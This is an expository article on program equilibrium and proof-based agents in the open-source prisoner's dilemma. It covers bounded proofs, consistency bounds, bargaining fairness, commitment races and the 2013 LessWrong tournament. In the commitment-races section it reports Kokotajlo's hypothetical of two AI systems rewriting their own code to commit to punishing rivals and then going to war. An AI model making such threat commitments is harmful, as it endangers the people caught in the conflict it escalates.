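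This argument has a gap if we measure proof length in symbols. To prove that A_k cooperates, S has to verify the proof that A_k found, which may take E(i) symbols rather than i + C. The premise could then be false, and A_k would have no guarantee that its opponent cooperates. Replacing i + C with h(i) = E(i) + C, with C large enough to cover the remaining steps, closes the gap and makes A_k unexploitable.

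The comment also claims that A_k and a similar agent B_n both cooperate if k and n are large enough, and both defect otherwise. It gives no proof, and neither do the later posts on Payor's lemma. The following argument, which is not from the literature, seems to establish the claim for the agents that use h(i):

1. Suppose "A_k cooperates" has a proof of at most h(i) symbols. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "if B_n's cooperation has a short proof, A_k cooperates". Let c be the number of symbols these lines add.
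2. B_n searches for proofs of exactly this kind. If n is at least h(i) + c, it finds one and cooperates.
3. S can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself by examining B_n's code. It therefore proves "if A_k's cooperation has a proof of at most h(i) symbols, B_n cooperates". The length of this proof grows only with the number of digits in i, k and n, so for a large enough i it has at most i symbols.
4. If k is at least i, A_k finds this proof and cooperates.
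5. S can verify the proof that A_k found, so "A_k cooperates" has a proof of at most h(i) symbols. By step 2, B_n cooperates too.

At smaller budgets the search may fail, but the two agents still make the same move, because neither ever cooperates with a defector.

The argument uses neither Löb's theorem nor Payor's lemma, and it shows how large a budget each agent needs. If step 3 takes 20,000 symbols and E(n) is 10n, a budget of 20,000 is enough for A_k, while B_n needs a little over 200,000. The same argument works if B_n is replaced by DupocBot(n), which cooperates as soon as it finds a proof that A_k cooperates. An agent with little time can therefore cooperate with a better-equipped opponent without first proving that the opponent will cooperate. It only has to prove that the opponent would respond to a proof of the agent's cooperation by cooperating, and the opponent does the longer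 verification.

The commenter thought the assumption was too strong and hoped to weaken it. A_k considers only how the opponent would respond to a proof that A_k cooperates, which may make it defect unnecessarily against some opponents, according to another comment.

### When predicting the opponent lowers the payoff

Proof-based agents give others a reason to be predictable only if people keep running them. But an owner who has to pay for the proof search does better against DupocBot by running CooperateBot than by running a proof-based agent. If enough owners switched to CooperateBot, DefectBot would do better than either.

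Scott Garrabrant studied a population of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. He used the same payoffs as above and subtracted a penalty of ε for each level of proof in an agent's definition. CooperateBot and DefectBot prove nothing, so they have no penalty. FairBot loses ε, and PrudentBot loses 2ε because it has to prove a statement that itself mentions proofs.

If each player chooses a single program without randomizing, mutual defection is the only equilibrium among the four programs. The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which gets the same cooperation for a smaller penalty. The best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to DefectBot is DefectBot. Garrabrant believes that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium if players may choose any agent definable in the same logical language, but he has not proved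 it.

The result changes if players choose their programs at random, or if the game takes place in a mixed population. Let c, f and p be the proportions of CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots, and suppose there are no DefectBots. The expected payoffs are

CooperateBot: 2c + 2f = 2 − 2p

FairBot: 2 − ε

PrudentBot: 3c + 2f + 2p − 2ε = 2 + c − 2ε.

In equilibrium all three payoffs must be equal, so p = ε/2 and c = ε, which leaves f = 1 − 3ε/2. Everyone gets 2 − ε, which is what two FairBots would each get. An owner who switches to DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from everyone else. That averages 1 + 2ε, which is less than 2 − ε as long as ε is below 1/3.

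| Penalty ε | CooperateBots | FairBots | PrudentBots | Payoff to each | Payoff to a DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 97% | 1% | 1.98 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 55% | 15% | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.60 | 1.80 (no longer an equilibrium) |

The CooperateBots avoid the penalty for checking their opponents, but lose 2 whenever they meet a PrudentBot. The PrudentBots incur the highest penalty and make up for it by exploiting CooperateBots. If the penalty for proofs increases, the equilibrium contains more CooperateBots and PrudentBots and fewer FairBots.

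Garrabrant showed that for small penalties this remains an equilibrium even if players can choose any agent in the same logical language. To do better, an agent would have to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot while being penalized for only one level of proof, and he proved that no such agent exists.

For small ε, the four programs have two other equilibria, both with a payoff of 1. In one, everyone is a DefectBot. In the other, a fraction ε are FairBots and the rest are DefectBots. A reader found another equilibrium for penalties between 1/4 and 1/3, in which all four programs are present and each gets 1 + 2ε.

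Garrabrant also simulated populations in which the more successful programs multiply. The cooperative equilibrium was unstable, because small disturbances slowly grew. But for small ε, almost every starting mixture led to long cycles rather than universal defection, and the population consisted almost entirely of FairBots most of the time. Eventually CooperateBots became common, PrudentBots spread by exploiting them, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots remained rare. However, a population that begins with almost nothing but DefectBots stays that way, because the few other agents meet each other too rarely to recover their penalties.

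The model leaves out one benefit of being easy to predict, because FairBot incurs the same penalty whether it analyses CooperateBot or a far more complicated program. A reader suggested that the penalty should depend on the length of the opponent's code or of the proof. Mutual cooperation gives each player only one unit more than mutual defection, so no owner would then accept a penalty of more than one unit to analyse an opponent. Players would therefore defect against a program whose analysis carried a larger penalty, even if they had enough time to finish the proof.

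## Why is it hard to prove that another agent's search will fail?

DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof, so an opponent can predict that it will cooperate by verifying that one proof. Other agents search for a reason to defect and cooperate if they find none. To predict that such an agent will cooperate, an opponent needs a *failure certificate*, a proof that the agent's search finds nothing. The certificate must rule out every string the agent might try, so it may be too long for an opponent with the same budget as the agent. In that case the agent will still cooperate, but a DupocBot with that budget defects because it cannot prove this.

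If an agent's search for a proof will fail, that failure can always be proved by checking every string the search could try, but such a proof would be astronomically long. A shorter argument may rule out all the strings together. The opponent's move depends on whether any such argument fits within the opponent's own search budget.

### AntiBot

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that some failure certificates are longer than the budget of the search they describe:

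```
AntiBot(k), given the source code of an opponent:
    for each string s of at most k symbols, in alphabetical order:
        if s is a proof in S that AntiBot(k)(AntiBot(k)) = D:
            return C
    return D
```

AntiBot works like LateDefectBot, except that the statement it tries to prove is always about a game against a copy of itself. As with LateDefectBot, the statement cannot have a proof of at most k symbols, because finding such a proof would make the statement false. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects.

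S has no proof of k symbols or fewer that AntiBot defects against its copy. A proof in S that the search fails becomes a proof that AntiBot defects once we add the few lines that draw that conclusion. The proof and those added lines must therefore total more than k symbols.

The game between DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) is a less contrived example. CupodBot cooperates there because its search fails, and the symmetry argument showed that no proof of k symbols or fewer can establish this. But neither example shows that every proof of a search's failure is too long.

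### DupocBot against CupodTrollBot

CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues define it as follows:

```
CupodTrollBot(k), given the source code of an opponent:
    for each string s of at most k symbols, in alphabetical order:
        if s is a proof in S that the opponent is exactly CupodBot(k):
            return D
    return C
```

Against DupocBot(k), CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of the false statement that DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) are the same program. S is sound, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates at every budget. To cooperate in return, DupocBot(k) would have to prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's k-symbol search fails. Each owner gets 2 if it can; otherwise DupocBot's owner gets 3 and CupodTrollBot's owner gets 0.

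Nobody knows which of these happens, because DupocBot's task is almost the same as proving that S contains no short contradiction. If DupocBot finds a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then S proves that "DupocBot(k) is CupodBot(k)" has no proof of at most k symbols. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines would turn a short contradiction in S into a proof that DupocBot(k) is CupodBot(k). S therefore also proves that it contains no contradiction of about k symbols.

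The reasoning also works in reverse. S can easily prove that the two programs differ, since their texts differ. A proof that they are identical would therefore lead to a contradiction with a proof only slightly longer. If S can prove that it has no contradiction of that length, it can prove in a few more lines that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

CupodTrollBot's owner could avoid the problem by rewriting the program. A version that compared the two texts directly would make the same moves, and S could prove with a short calculation that this version cooperates with DupocBot. The owner could also keep the proof search but have the program look for a proof that the opponent is *not* CupodBot(k), and cooperate if it finds one. DupocBot would then have to verify only one short proof, however many strings the full search would cover.

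### How long is a proof that there is no short contradiction?

Con_S(n) is the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove Con_S(n) for all n at once, though it can for any particular n. *Bounded consistency* is the problem of finding the length of the shortest proof of Con_S(n) in S.

According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016), Harvey Friedman proved that the length is at least n^ε for some ε greater than 0, and asked in 1979 whether it is at most a polynomial in n. Pudlák later showed that it is, for theories including Peano arithmetic.

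The lower bound comes from the statement "AntiBot(k) defects against its copy", which is true exactly when it has no proof of at most k symbols, because AntiBot defects exactly when its search for such a proof fails. If the statement had such a proof, S could verify that proof in about E(k) symbols, where E is Critch's proof expansion function, and conclude that AntiBot cooperates. This would give a contradiction of roughly k + E(k) symbols. This argument can be carried out in S, so a proof of Con_S(k + E(k)), which rules out such a contradiction, needs only a few more lines to become a proof that AntiBot defects. Since a proof that AntiBot defects takes more than k symbols, a proof of Con_S(k + E(k)) takes nearly k.

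The strength of the bound therefore depends on E. If E(k) is 10k, a proof of Con_S(n) needs at least about n/11 symbols. If E is a polynomial of higher degree, ε is roughly one divided by that degree, as *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) notes in its version of the proof. The degree of 16 that Duclaux and colleagues proved for S would make ε about 1/16. If n is a trillion, the bound would then be less than six symbols, which is too low to rule out any proof.

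For the upper bound, Pudlák uses the fact that a proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity. S cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity. S can then prove that the axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth. Every line of a proof of n symbols is therefore true, so none is a contradiction. This argument's length grows polynomially with n, so it is far shorter than checking every string.

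The bounds are closer together for proofs that may use an extra rule, which Pudlák calls Rosser's C-rule. Once we have proved that an object with a certain property exists, the rule lets us name the object and refer to it without repeating the property.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic, standard rules | n^ε | polynomial in n |
| Certain theories with finitely many axioms, with the C-rule | a constant times n/(log n)² | a constant times n |

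Neither row of the table settles the game between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot. Duclaux and colleagues calculate that if DupocBot finds its proof, S proves Con_S(n) in about n symbols, exceeding n by an amount that grows only like (log n)². A proof of 2n symbols would be too long, so a linear upper bound settles the game only if its constant is essentially 1. The linear bound in the table also does not cover Peano arithmetic, which needs infinitely many axioms.

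The answer may also depend on how one measures proof length. Pudlák allows a derived line to be used any number of times in a proof. In the system that Duclaux and colleagues formalized, a proof is a tree, so a line must appear twice if two later steps need it. Pudlák warns that converting a proof into a tree may make it exponentially longer.

Later work has not closed the gap. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* describes results like Friedman's as the best lower bounds known. If proving Con_S(n) took clearly more than n symbols, DupocBot would defect against CupodTrollBot. A proof of about n symbols would lead to cooperation only if it left room for the few lines that complete the certificate. Known methods give much longer proofs, so defection seems more likely, but nobody has shown that a proof that short is impossible.

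### Larger budgets and stronger opponents

If the polynomial bound applies to S, a DupocBot with a much larger budget than CupodTrollBot's can find the certificate. For example, if certificates for searches of k symbols take about k² symbols, a DupocBot with a budget somewhat above 10¹⁸ cooperates with CupodTrollBot(10⁹). Searching for the certificate is also unnecessary, because *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) points out that a computer can construct these consistency proofs in polynomial time. CupodTrollBot's owner could attach one to the program for DupocBot to check.

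DupocBot may not be able to prove that an opponent's search will fail if that search uses a stronger proof system than its own. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves that S is consistent, then the shortest proofs in S of Con_T(n), the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less, grow faster than any polynomial in n. DupocBot might then need an exponentially larger budget to certify that a search in T fails. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) also states the conjecture for the case where T is S plus the axiom that S is consistent. Even a weaker version, in which S lacks polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for at least one T, would imply that P ≠ NP, so a proof is unlikely soon.

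Extra axioms do not always cause this difficulty. Pudlák reports an unpublished theorem by Pavel Hrubeš that, for some theories S, there is a true sentence that S cannot prove, yet S has polynomial-length proofs that the stronger theory formed by adding this sentence contains no short contradiction.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot and DupocBot defect against DefectBot because they search for a proof that it cooperates and don't find one. PrudentBot therefore has to prove that this search fails before it can cooperate with either of them.

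The unbounded PrudentBot of Barasz and colleagues first searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent cooperates with it. It then searches for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, this time in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can therefore rule out such a proof and conclude that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

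The same argument, carried out in PA+1, shows that PrudentBot itself defects against DefectBot. When two PrudentBots meet, each one's second search therefore succeeds, so each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. By Löb's theorem, they both cooperate, as two FairBots do. If both searches used PA, PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with its copy. Using a system stronger than PA+1 for the second search would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

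Critch and colleagues had asked for a version with a time limit that proves both conditions within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues define one, in which both searches use S, and determine its moves against 14 programs at large budgets. Some of its games depend on whether failure certificates fit into k symbols:

| Opponent of PrudentBot(k) | If the certificates fit | If they do not fit |
|---|---|---|
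| Its own copy | both cooperate | both defect |
| DupocBot(k) | both cooperate | both defect |
| CIMCIC(k) | both cooperate | both defect |
| CupodBot(k) | both defect | PrudentBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |

If the certificates do not fit, the bounded PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs, including its own copy. It then makes the same moves as DefectBot but can earn more. CupodBot proves that DefectBot defects, so it defects in return. It finds no proof that PrudentBot defects, so it cooperates, and PrudentBot's owner gets 3.

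Duclaux and colleagues write that an agent with a proof budget can move only to a larger budget, not to a stronger system. This is true if all programs must search in S, but a programmer could run PrudentBot's second search in a stronger system, as Barasz and colleagues did, and still keep the limit of k symbols. The following argument, which is not from the literature, suggests that this restores cooperation. Let S⁺ be S plus the axiom that S is consistent.

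1. A proof in S that DefectBot cooperates with DupocBot(k) would make S inconsistent. S⁺ can rule this out for all k at once, so for any particular k it proves that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot in a number of symbols that grows only with the number of digits in k.
2. For large k, PrudentBot(k)'s second search therefore succeeds against DupocBot(k). S can verify this by checking the proof from step 1.
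3. PrudentBot(k) now cooperates with DupocBot(k) if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that DupocBot(k) cooperates with it. DupocBot(k) follows the corresponding rule, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate at large budgets.

The same argument applies to two copies of this PrudentBot. If it is right, the open question affects only the version that runs both searches in S. Barasz and colleagues' claim that their theorems apply to real programs "with the right parameters" then still holds in this case.

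Some pairs of agents still face this problem even with a stronger system. To prove that this PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, an opponent would have to prove that a search in S⁺ fails. In the unbounded setting, Barasz and colleagues use PA+2 for the corresponding proof, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

### The pairs whose outcome is unknown

Duclaux and colleagues tried to determine the outcome of every game among twelve programs, not including PrudentBot, at large, equal budgets. There are 78 pairs, counting each program against its own copy. They settled 69 of them and showed that the other nine depend on whether a particular failure certificate fits into the budget.

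All nine undecided pairs include DupocBot or CIMCIC. Their opponents are these:

- DBot defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- EBot also defects against programs that would cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move.
- CupodTrollBot, and DupocTrollBot, which is the same program with DupocBot as its target.
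- CupodBot, and DIMDID ("defect if my defection implies your defection"), which is CIMCIC with the two moves exchanged.

| Undecided games | Search whose failure needs a certificate |
|---|---|
| DupocBot and CIMCIC, each against DBot and EBot (4 games) | DupocBot's or CIMCIC's own search when it plays DefectBot |
| DupocBot and CIMCIC, each against CupodTrollBot (2 games) | CupodTrollBot's |
| CIMCIC against DupocTrollBot | DupocTrollBot's |
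| DupocBot against DIMDID | DIMDID's |
| CIMCIC against CupodBot | CupodBot's |

In the first row, DupocBot has to predict the result of its own search. DBot runs DupocBot against DefectBot, sees it defect, and therefore cooperates. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot must show within k symbols that it would find no proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. It would find none, but proving this in S again requires proving that S has no contradiction of about k symbols.

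The outcome of CIMCIC against CupodBot, which was Open Problem 5 in Critch and colleagues' list, depends on two proof searches. If CIMCIC proves that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate. Otherwise CIMCIC defects. If CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, it defects too. If it can't, it cooperates and CupodBot's owner gets 0. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the game to these three outcomes. The later work explains what the result depends on but does not determine it.

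When Duclaux and colleagues need a definite outcome for an undecided pair, they assume that the certificate does not fit. DupocBot or CIMCIC then defects in all nine games while its opponent cooperates. They call this assumption a convention and repeat their population experiments with the opposite one. It might be that neither assumption holds at every budget, because whether a certificate fits is a separate question about a finite set of strings for each value of k. A certificate could fit at some budgets and be too long at others.

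## When does being easy to predict do harm?

An opponent can predict CooperateBot's move without a failure certificate, because CooperateBot does not search for anything. But an opponent that can predict its cooperation this easily can also safely defect.

### Predictable moves and predictable conditions

Three of the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main experiments exploit CooperateBot. DefectBot does so without reading any code, while DBot and EBot do so because CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot.

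A program can be exploited even if its move depends on the opponent's code. DBot cooperates with any program that would defect against DefectBot. DefectBot defects against copies of itself, so DBot cooperates with it and DBot's owner gets 0. At least four programs in the library exploit DBot, compared with three that exploit CooperateBot.

DBot mistakenly tests the opponent's move against a third program. DupocBot and CIMCIC avoid this because their proofs concern the opponent's move against themselves. An opponent may know DupocBot's whole source code and predict its move in every game, but it can profit from this only by cooperating.

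### When only one program can read the other

Suppose Alice's program receives Bob's source code, but Bob's program receives nothing. Bob's program then makes the same move whatever Alice submits. Her program can work out that move, but defecting earns her one unit more whichever move it is. She should therefore submit DefectBot, which doesn't use Bob's code. Bob can foresee this, so he should defect too, and each gets 1.

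Alice could do better with DupocBot if Bob knew she had submitted it, because he would then submit CooperateBot and both would get 2. But his program cannot check what she submitted. Once Bob has chosen CooperateBot, Alice gains one unit by replacing DupocBot with DefectBot, since Bob's program cooperates either way. Bob's openness allows Alice to reward him for cooperating, but she would have a reason to do so only if his program could read hers.

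Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if the player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. In any equilibrium, such a player's move must be the best reply to the opponent's move. Otherwise the player could gain by substituting a program that made the best reply, because the opponent would respond as before. In the prisoner's dilemma the best reply is always D. Alice has undetectable deviations because Bob's program gets no information about hers, but the theorem also applies to some cases in which code is partly visible.

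Bob may still have outside evidence about Alice, such as her reputation. Let m be the probability that she submitted a DupocBot with a large enough budget, and suppose she otherwise submitted DefectBot. Bob's expected payoff is 2m if he submits CooperateBot and 1 if he submits DefectBot, so he should submit CooperateBot if m is more than 1/2. In that case, being easy to predict helps him, but it doesn't change what Alice should do.

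### Uneven offers

Against a given opponent, DupocBot and the other programs above either always cooperate or always defect. Tennenholtz also let programs randomize, which allows deals that lie between full cooperation and full defection.

Consider an agent that accepts any deal worth more to its owner than mutual defection, which pays 1. An opponent that can predict this might offer to cooperate with probability 0.6 in return for certain cooperation, and threaten to defect otherwise. If the agent accepts, the expected payoffs are

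agent: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

opponent: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

The agent accepts because 1.2 is more than 1. If the opponent had expected a refusal, it would have done better to offer full cooperation, which pays each side 2. An opponent that cooperates with probability x gets 3 − x and leaves the agent 2x. It can therefore lower x almost to 1/2, where it gets nearly 2.5 and the agent gets barely more than 1. The agent's policy does harm because the opponent can deduce from it the worst offer the agent will take.

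DupocBot doesn't accept such offers. If an opponent cooperates only with probability 0.6, S cannot prove that it cooperates, so DupocBot defects and both owners get 1.

An uneven deal can also be an equilibrium. Suppose Row's program always cooperates with one particular program text, which Column submits, and Column's program cooperates with Row's with probability 0.6. Both programs defect against anything else. Row then gets 1.2 on average and Column gets 2.4, and either player would get at most 1 by switching to another program.

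Tennenholtz's theorem covers every such deal that gives both players at least 1. If Row cooperates with probability r and Column with probability c, the payoff table gives

Row: 1 − r + 2c

Column: 1 − c + 2r.

Both players receive at least 1 whenever neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other. All these combinations of cooperation rates are equilibrium outcomes, and the theorem gives no reason to expect equal rates rather than unequal ones.

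*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to players who coordinate their random choices. Coordination adds no new payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma, because the formulas above depend only on how often each player cooperates. It does matter in another of the paper's games. There, two players who both fight get 2 each, a player who fights alone gets 10 while the other gets 0, and both get 0 if neither fights. If one coin toss decides who fights, each player gets 5 on average. If they randomize independently and both fight with the same probability, each can get at most 3.125 on average.

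Kalai and colleagues also give an example in which the even outcome stands out. A divorcing couple play a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can either hire a lawyer or choose a move without one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the other options, whatever the other spouse does, so we can expect both spouses to hire one and cooperate. But this depends on the short list of options. If one spouse could hire a lawyer who cooperates in only six cases out of ten, and the other could hire a lawyer who agrees to this, the uneven settlement would also be an equilibrium.

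Because there are so many equilibria, the owners have to expect the same one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof very brittle. If Row submits the program for the even deal and Column submits the program for the uneven one, neither program finds the text it checks for, so both defect.

### Refusing often enough

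An agent can protect itself from uneven offers by sometimes refusing them. In a forum comment, Shlomi suggests accepting such an offer with a probability just low enough that the other side expects less than it would have got from a fair one. For example, if a fair trade would give each side $10 and the other trader proposes to take $15 and leave the agent $4, the agent should accept less than two thirds of the time.

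In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agent accepts the offer of 0.6 with probability a, and both programs defect if it refuses. The opponent then expects

2.4a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 1.4a.

This is less than 2, the payoff from an even deal, if a is below 5/7, or about 71%. If the offer is to cooperate with probability x, the limit on a is 1/(2 − x).

| Opponent's probability of cooperating | Payoffs if the agent accepts (agent, opponent) | Agent must accept less often than | Agent's average payoff at that limit |
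|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8, 2.1 | 91% | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 1.6, 2.2 | 83% | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.2, 2.4 | 71% | 1.14 |

The agent loses little by refusing here. Against an opponent that will never offer more than 0.6, it averages 1.14 instead of 1.2. If it refused every uneven offer, as DupocBot does, it would get 1.

The opponent should be able to predict the agent's policy but not its individual decisions. If the opponent could read the agent's random number in advance, it would make the uneven offer whenever the agent was going to accept it, and the even offer otherwise. The agent must therefore draw the number after the opponent has fixed its offer.

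The deterrent also depends on what other agents do. An opponent that doesn't know which agent it will meet bases its decision on the average acceptance rate. If one agent in ten accepts everything, the others have to keep their own acceptance rate below 68% to hold the average under 5/7. If more than five agents in seven accept everything, the rest cannot make the uneven offer unprofitable even by always refusing.

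### Disagreements about what is fair

Shlomi credits the rule to Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Yudkowsky's example is a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds. Each player scores 12 in total if both always cooperate, and 8 if both always defect. The opponent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the agent cooperates in all four, so the agent would score 9 and the opponent 14. Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that the agent should refuse, because if it accepted, opponents who could read its code would never offer anything better.

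Yudkowsky then considers an opponent that honestly believes (11, 13) is fair. An agent that accepted this outcome would give others a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor themselves. But it could accept (10, 11). Both would still do better than 8, and the opponent would not gain from its standard, because it would get less than the 12 it could have had from the even deal. He concludes that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the bargain it considers fair. Random refusal satisfies this principle. If the agent accepts the offer of 0.6 with probability 0.7, the average payoffs are 1.14 and 1.98, both below 2.

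The policy does harm when the two sides follow it with different standards of fairness. For example, Row might think (2, 2) is fair, while Column thinks (1.6, 2.2) is fair because Column's program cost more to write.

- If Column proposes (1.6, 2.2), Row accepts just under five times in six. The averages are about 1.5 for Row and 2 for Column.
- If Row proposes (2, 2), Column has to keep Row's average below 1.6, so it accepts just under three times in five. Both average about 1.6.

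Both players would gain if either of them gave in completely, but then the one who gave in would invite more such demands.

A reader, Stuart, proposed a rule that wastes less, under which each player receives what the other considers fair for it. In Yudkowsky's example the agent would get 11 and the opponent 12, so both would do better than at (10, 11). Neither can gain by exaggerating, because a player's own standard determines only the other player's payoff. Another reader objected that the opponent would get 12 however little it left the agent, so an opponent with even a slight wish to hurt the agent would leave it less. Under Yudkowsky's policy, each step away from the fair outcome also lowers the opponent's payoff, which gives such an opponent a reason to stop. Other readers pointed out that this penalty can be made very small, which brings the result close to Stuart's.

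None of these rules determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that the agent already has a "magical" definition of fairness, because one player's payoffs can be rescaled without changing that player's choices, and a split that is equal on one scale is unequal on another. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later forum post that formalizes his policy, also starts by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

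### The race to commit first

Refusal deters only opponents whose offers can still change. If an opponent's program makes one fixed demand and ignores everything else, an agent that reads it can either accept the demand or refuse and get a payoff of 1. Each owner would therefore like to submit the simple, fixed program and let the other side adapt.

Suppose an owner can choose between two programs. One adapts: it cooperates with another adapting program and accepts any deal worth more than 1. The other demands certain cooperation in return for cooperating with probability 0.6, and otherwise defects. The payoffs, with Row's first, are

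| | Column's program adapts | Column's program demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's program adapts** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 2.4 |
| **Row's program demands** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

The choice between programs now has the structure of Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Demanding is best if the other program adapts, and adapting is best if the other demands. In one equilibrium, each owner chooses to demand with probability 2/3, without knowing the other's choice. Both then demand in four games out of nine, and the average payoff is about 1.47, well below the 2 each could have had.

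*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this situation for agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats, however they came about. In Chicken, it wins by being the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window. Being first depends on which commitments an agent has learned about when it makes its own, so a program that never reads its opponent counts as first even if both programs run at the same moment.

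The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each rewrite their own code to punish bullies before either knows of the other. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet years later they go to war.

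Two reasonable standards can clash. Suppose two parties divide $100, but the second can use at most $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each party $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each party could gain, which gives the first about $67 and the second $33. If each party is committed to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about $117.

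One objection is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would foresee such a disaster and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early discourages the thinking this would require. Others may object that people seldom make serious threats or fight destructive battles. He answers that software can bind itself by changing its own code, that others can verify such a commitment more easily, and that reputation may restrain such agents less than it restrains people. He adds that people do threaten and fight each other where nobody enforces order. He is not certain that the problem is big, and describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

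The refusal policy removes the advantage of committing first in the example above. If the adapting program accepts the uneven demand only 70% of the time, a demanding program gets 1.98 against it and the adapting program gets 1.14. Adapting is then better whatever the other owner does, because it gets 2 instead of 1.98 against an adapting program and 1.14 instead of 1 against a demanding one. This policy is also a commitment, but two owners can both adopt it without a clash because it specifies a response to every offer and makes no fixed demand. They do have to agree that (2, 2) is the fair outcome, whereas Kokotajlo's two AI systems could not agree on what was fair in their own dispute.

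*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He still thought his proposal might work for the narrower purpose of keeping a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

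Under Stuart's rule, each party would receive what the other considers fair, so the first would get $50 of the $100 and the second $33. They would lose the $17 by which their demands overlap, instead of the whole sum. But both would have to build the rule into their commitments before they met.

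## What happened when such programs were played against each other?

Almost every outcome so far comes from a proof about what two programs would do. In 2013, however, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong in which people submitted working programs that could read each other's code.

### The 2013 tournament

Each contestant submitted a function written in the programming language Scheme. The function received the opponent's source code and had to return C or D. Every function played every other function once, with the payoffs from the table at the start, and the contestant with the highest total won half a bitcoin. The rules allowed only one entry per person and no shared code, so nobody could fill the tournament with CliqueBots.

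A program had ten seconds to answer. If it failed, its owner got what cooperating would have earned, and the opponent got what it would have earned against a defector. Failing to answer was therefore always one unit worse than defecting.

Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries with scores from 20 to 39. Margaret Sy won with 39 points from 20 games, ahead of rpglover64 (38) and THE BLACK KNIGHT (36). All three submitted programs that ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. Sy's program defected about 80% of the time, and the other two about half the time.

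The random programs' success was partly luck. If a program defects with probability d, its average payoff against an opponent that ignores its code rises with d. Against an opponent that simulates it once and copies the simulated move, it averages 2(1 − d) + d = 2 − d, which falls as d rises. Against a mixture of these two kinds of opponent, the average payoff is a straight line in d, so the best program either always defects or always cooperates. But random moves make a single tournament's scores more variable, which helps some random program finish near the top.

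A reader later ran the tournament another 100 times:

| Entry | Behaviour | Score in 2013 | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | waited nine seconds, then defected, except against CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | defected in all 20 games in 2013 | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | random, 80% defection | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | simulated the opponent | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | random, 50% defection | 36 | 32.48 |
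| rpglover64 | random, 50% defection | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

The two programs that chose evenly between C and D averaged about 32.3, close to the straight line's prediction of 31.1, the midpoint between the scores of the CooperateBots and selbram's defector. The two programs' own scores differ by almost half a point even though they played the same strategy, so the reruns do not show which of Sy and BloodyShrimp ranks higher.

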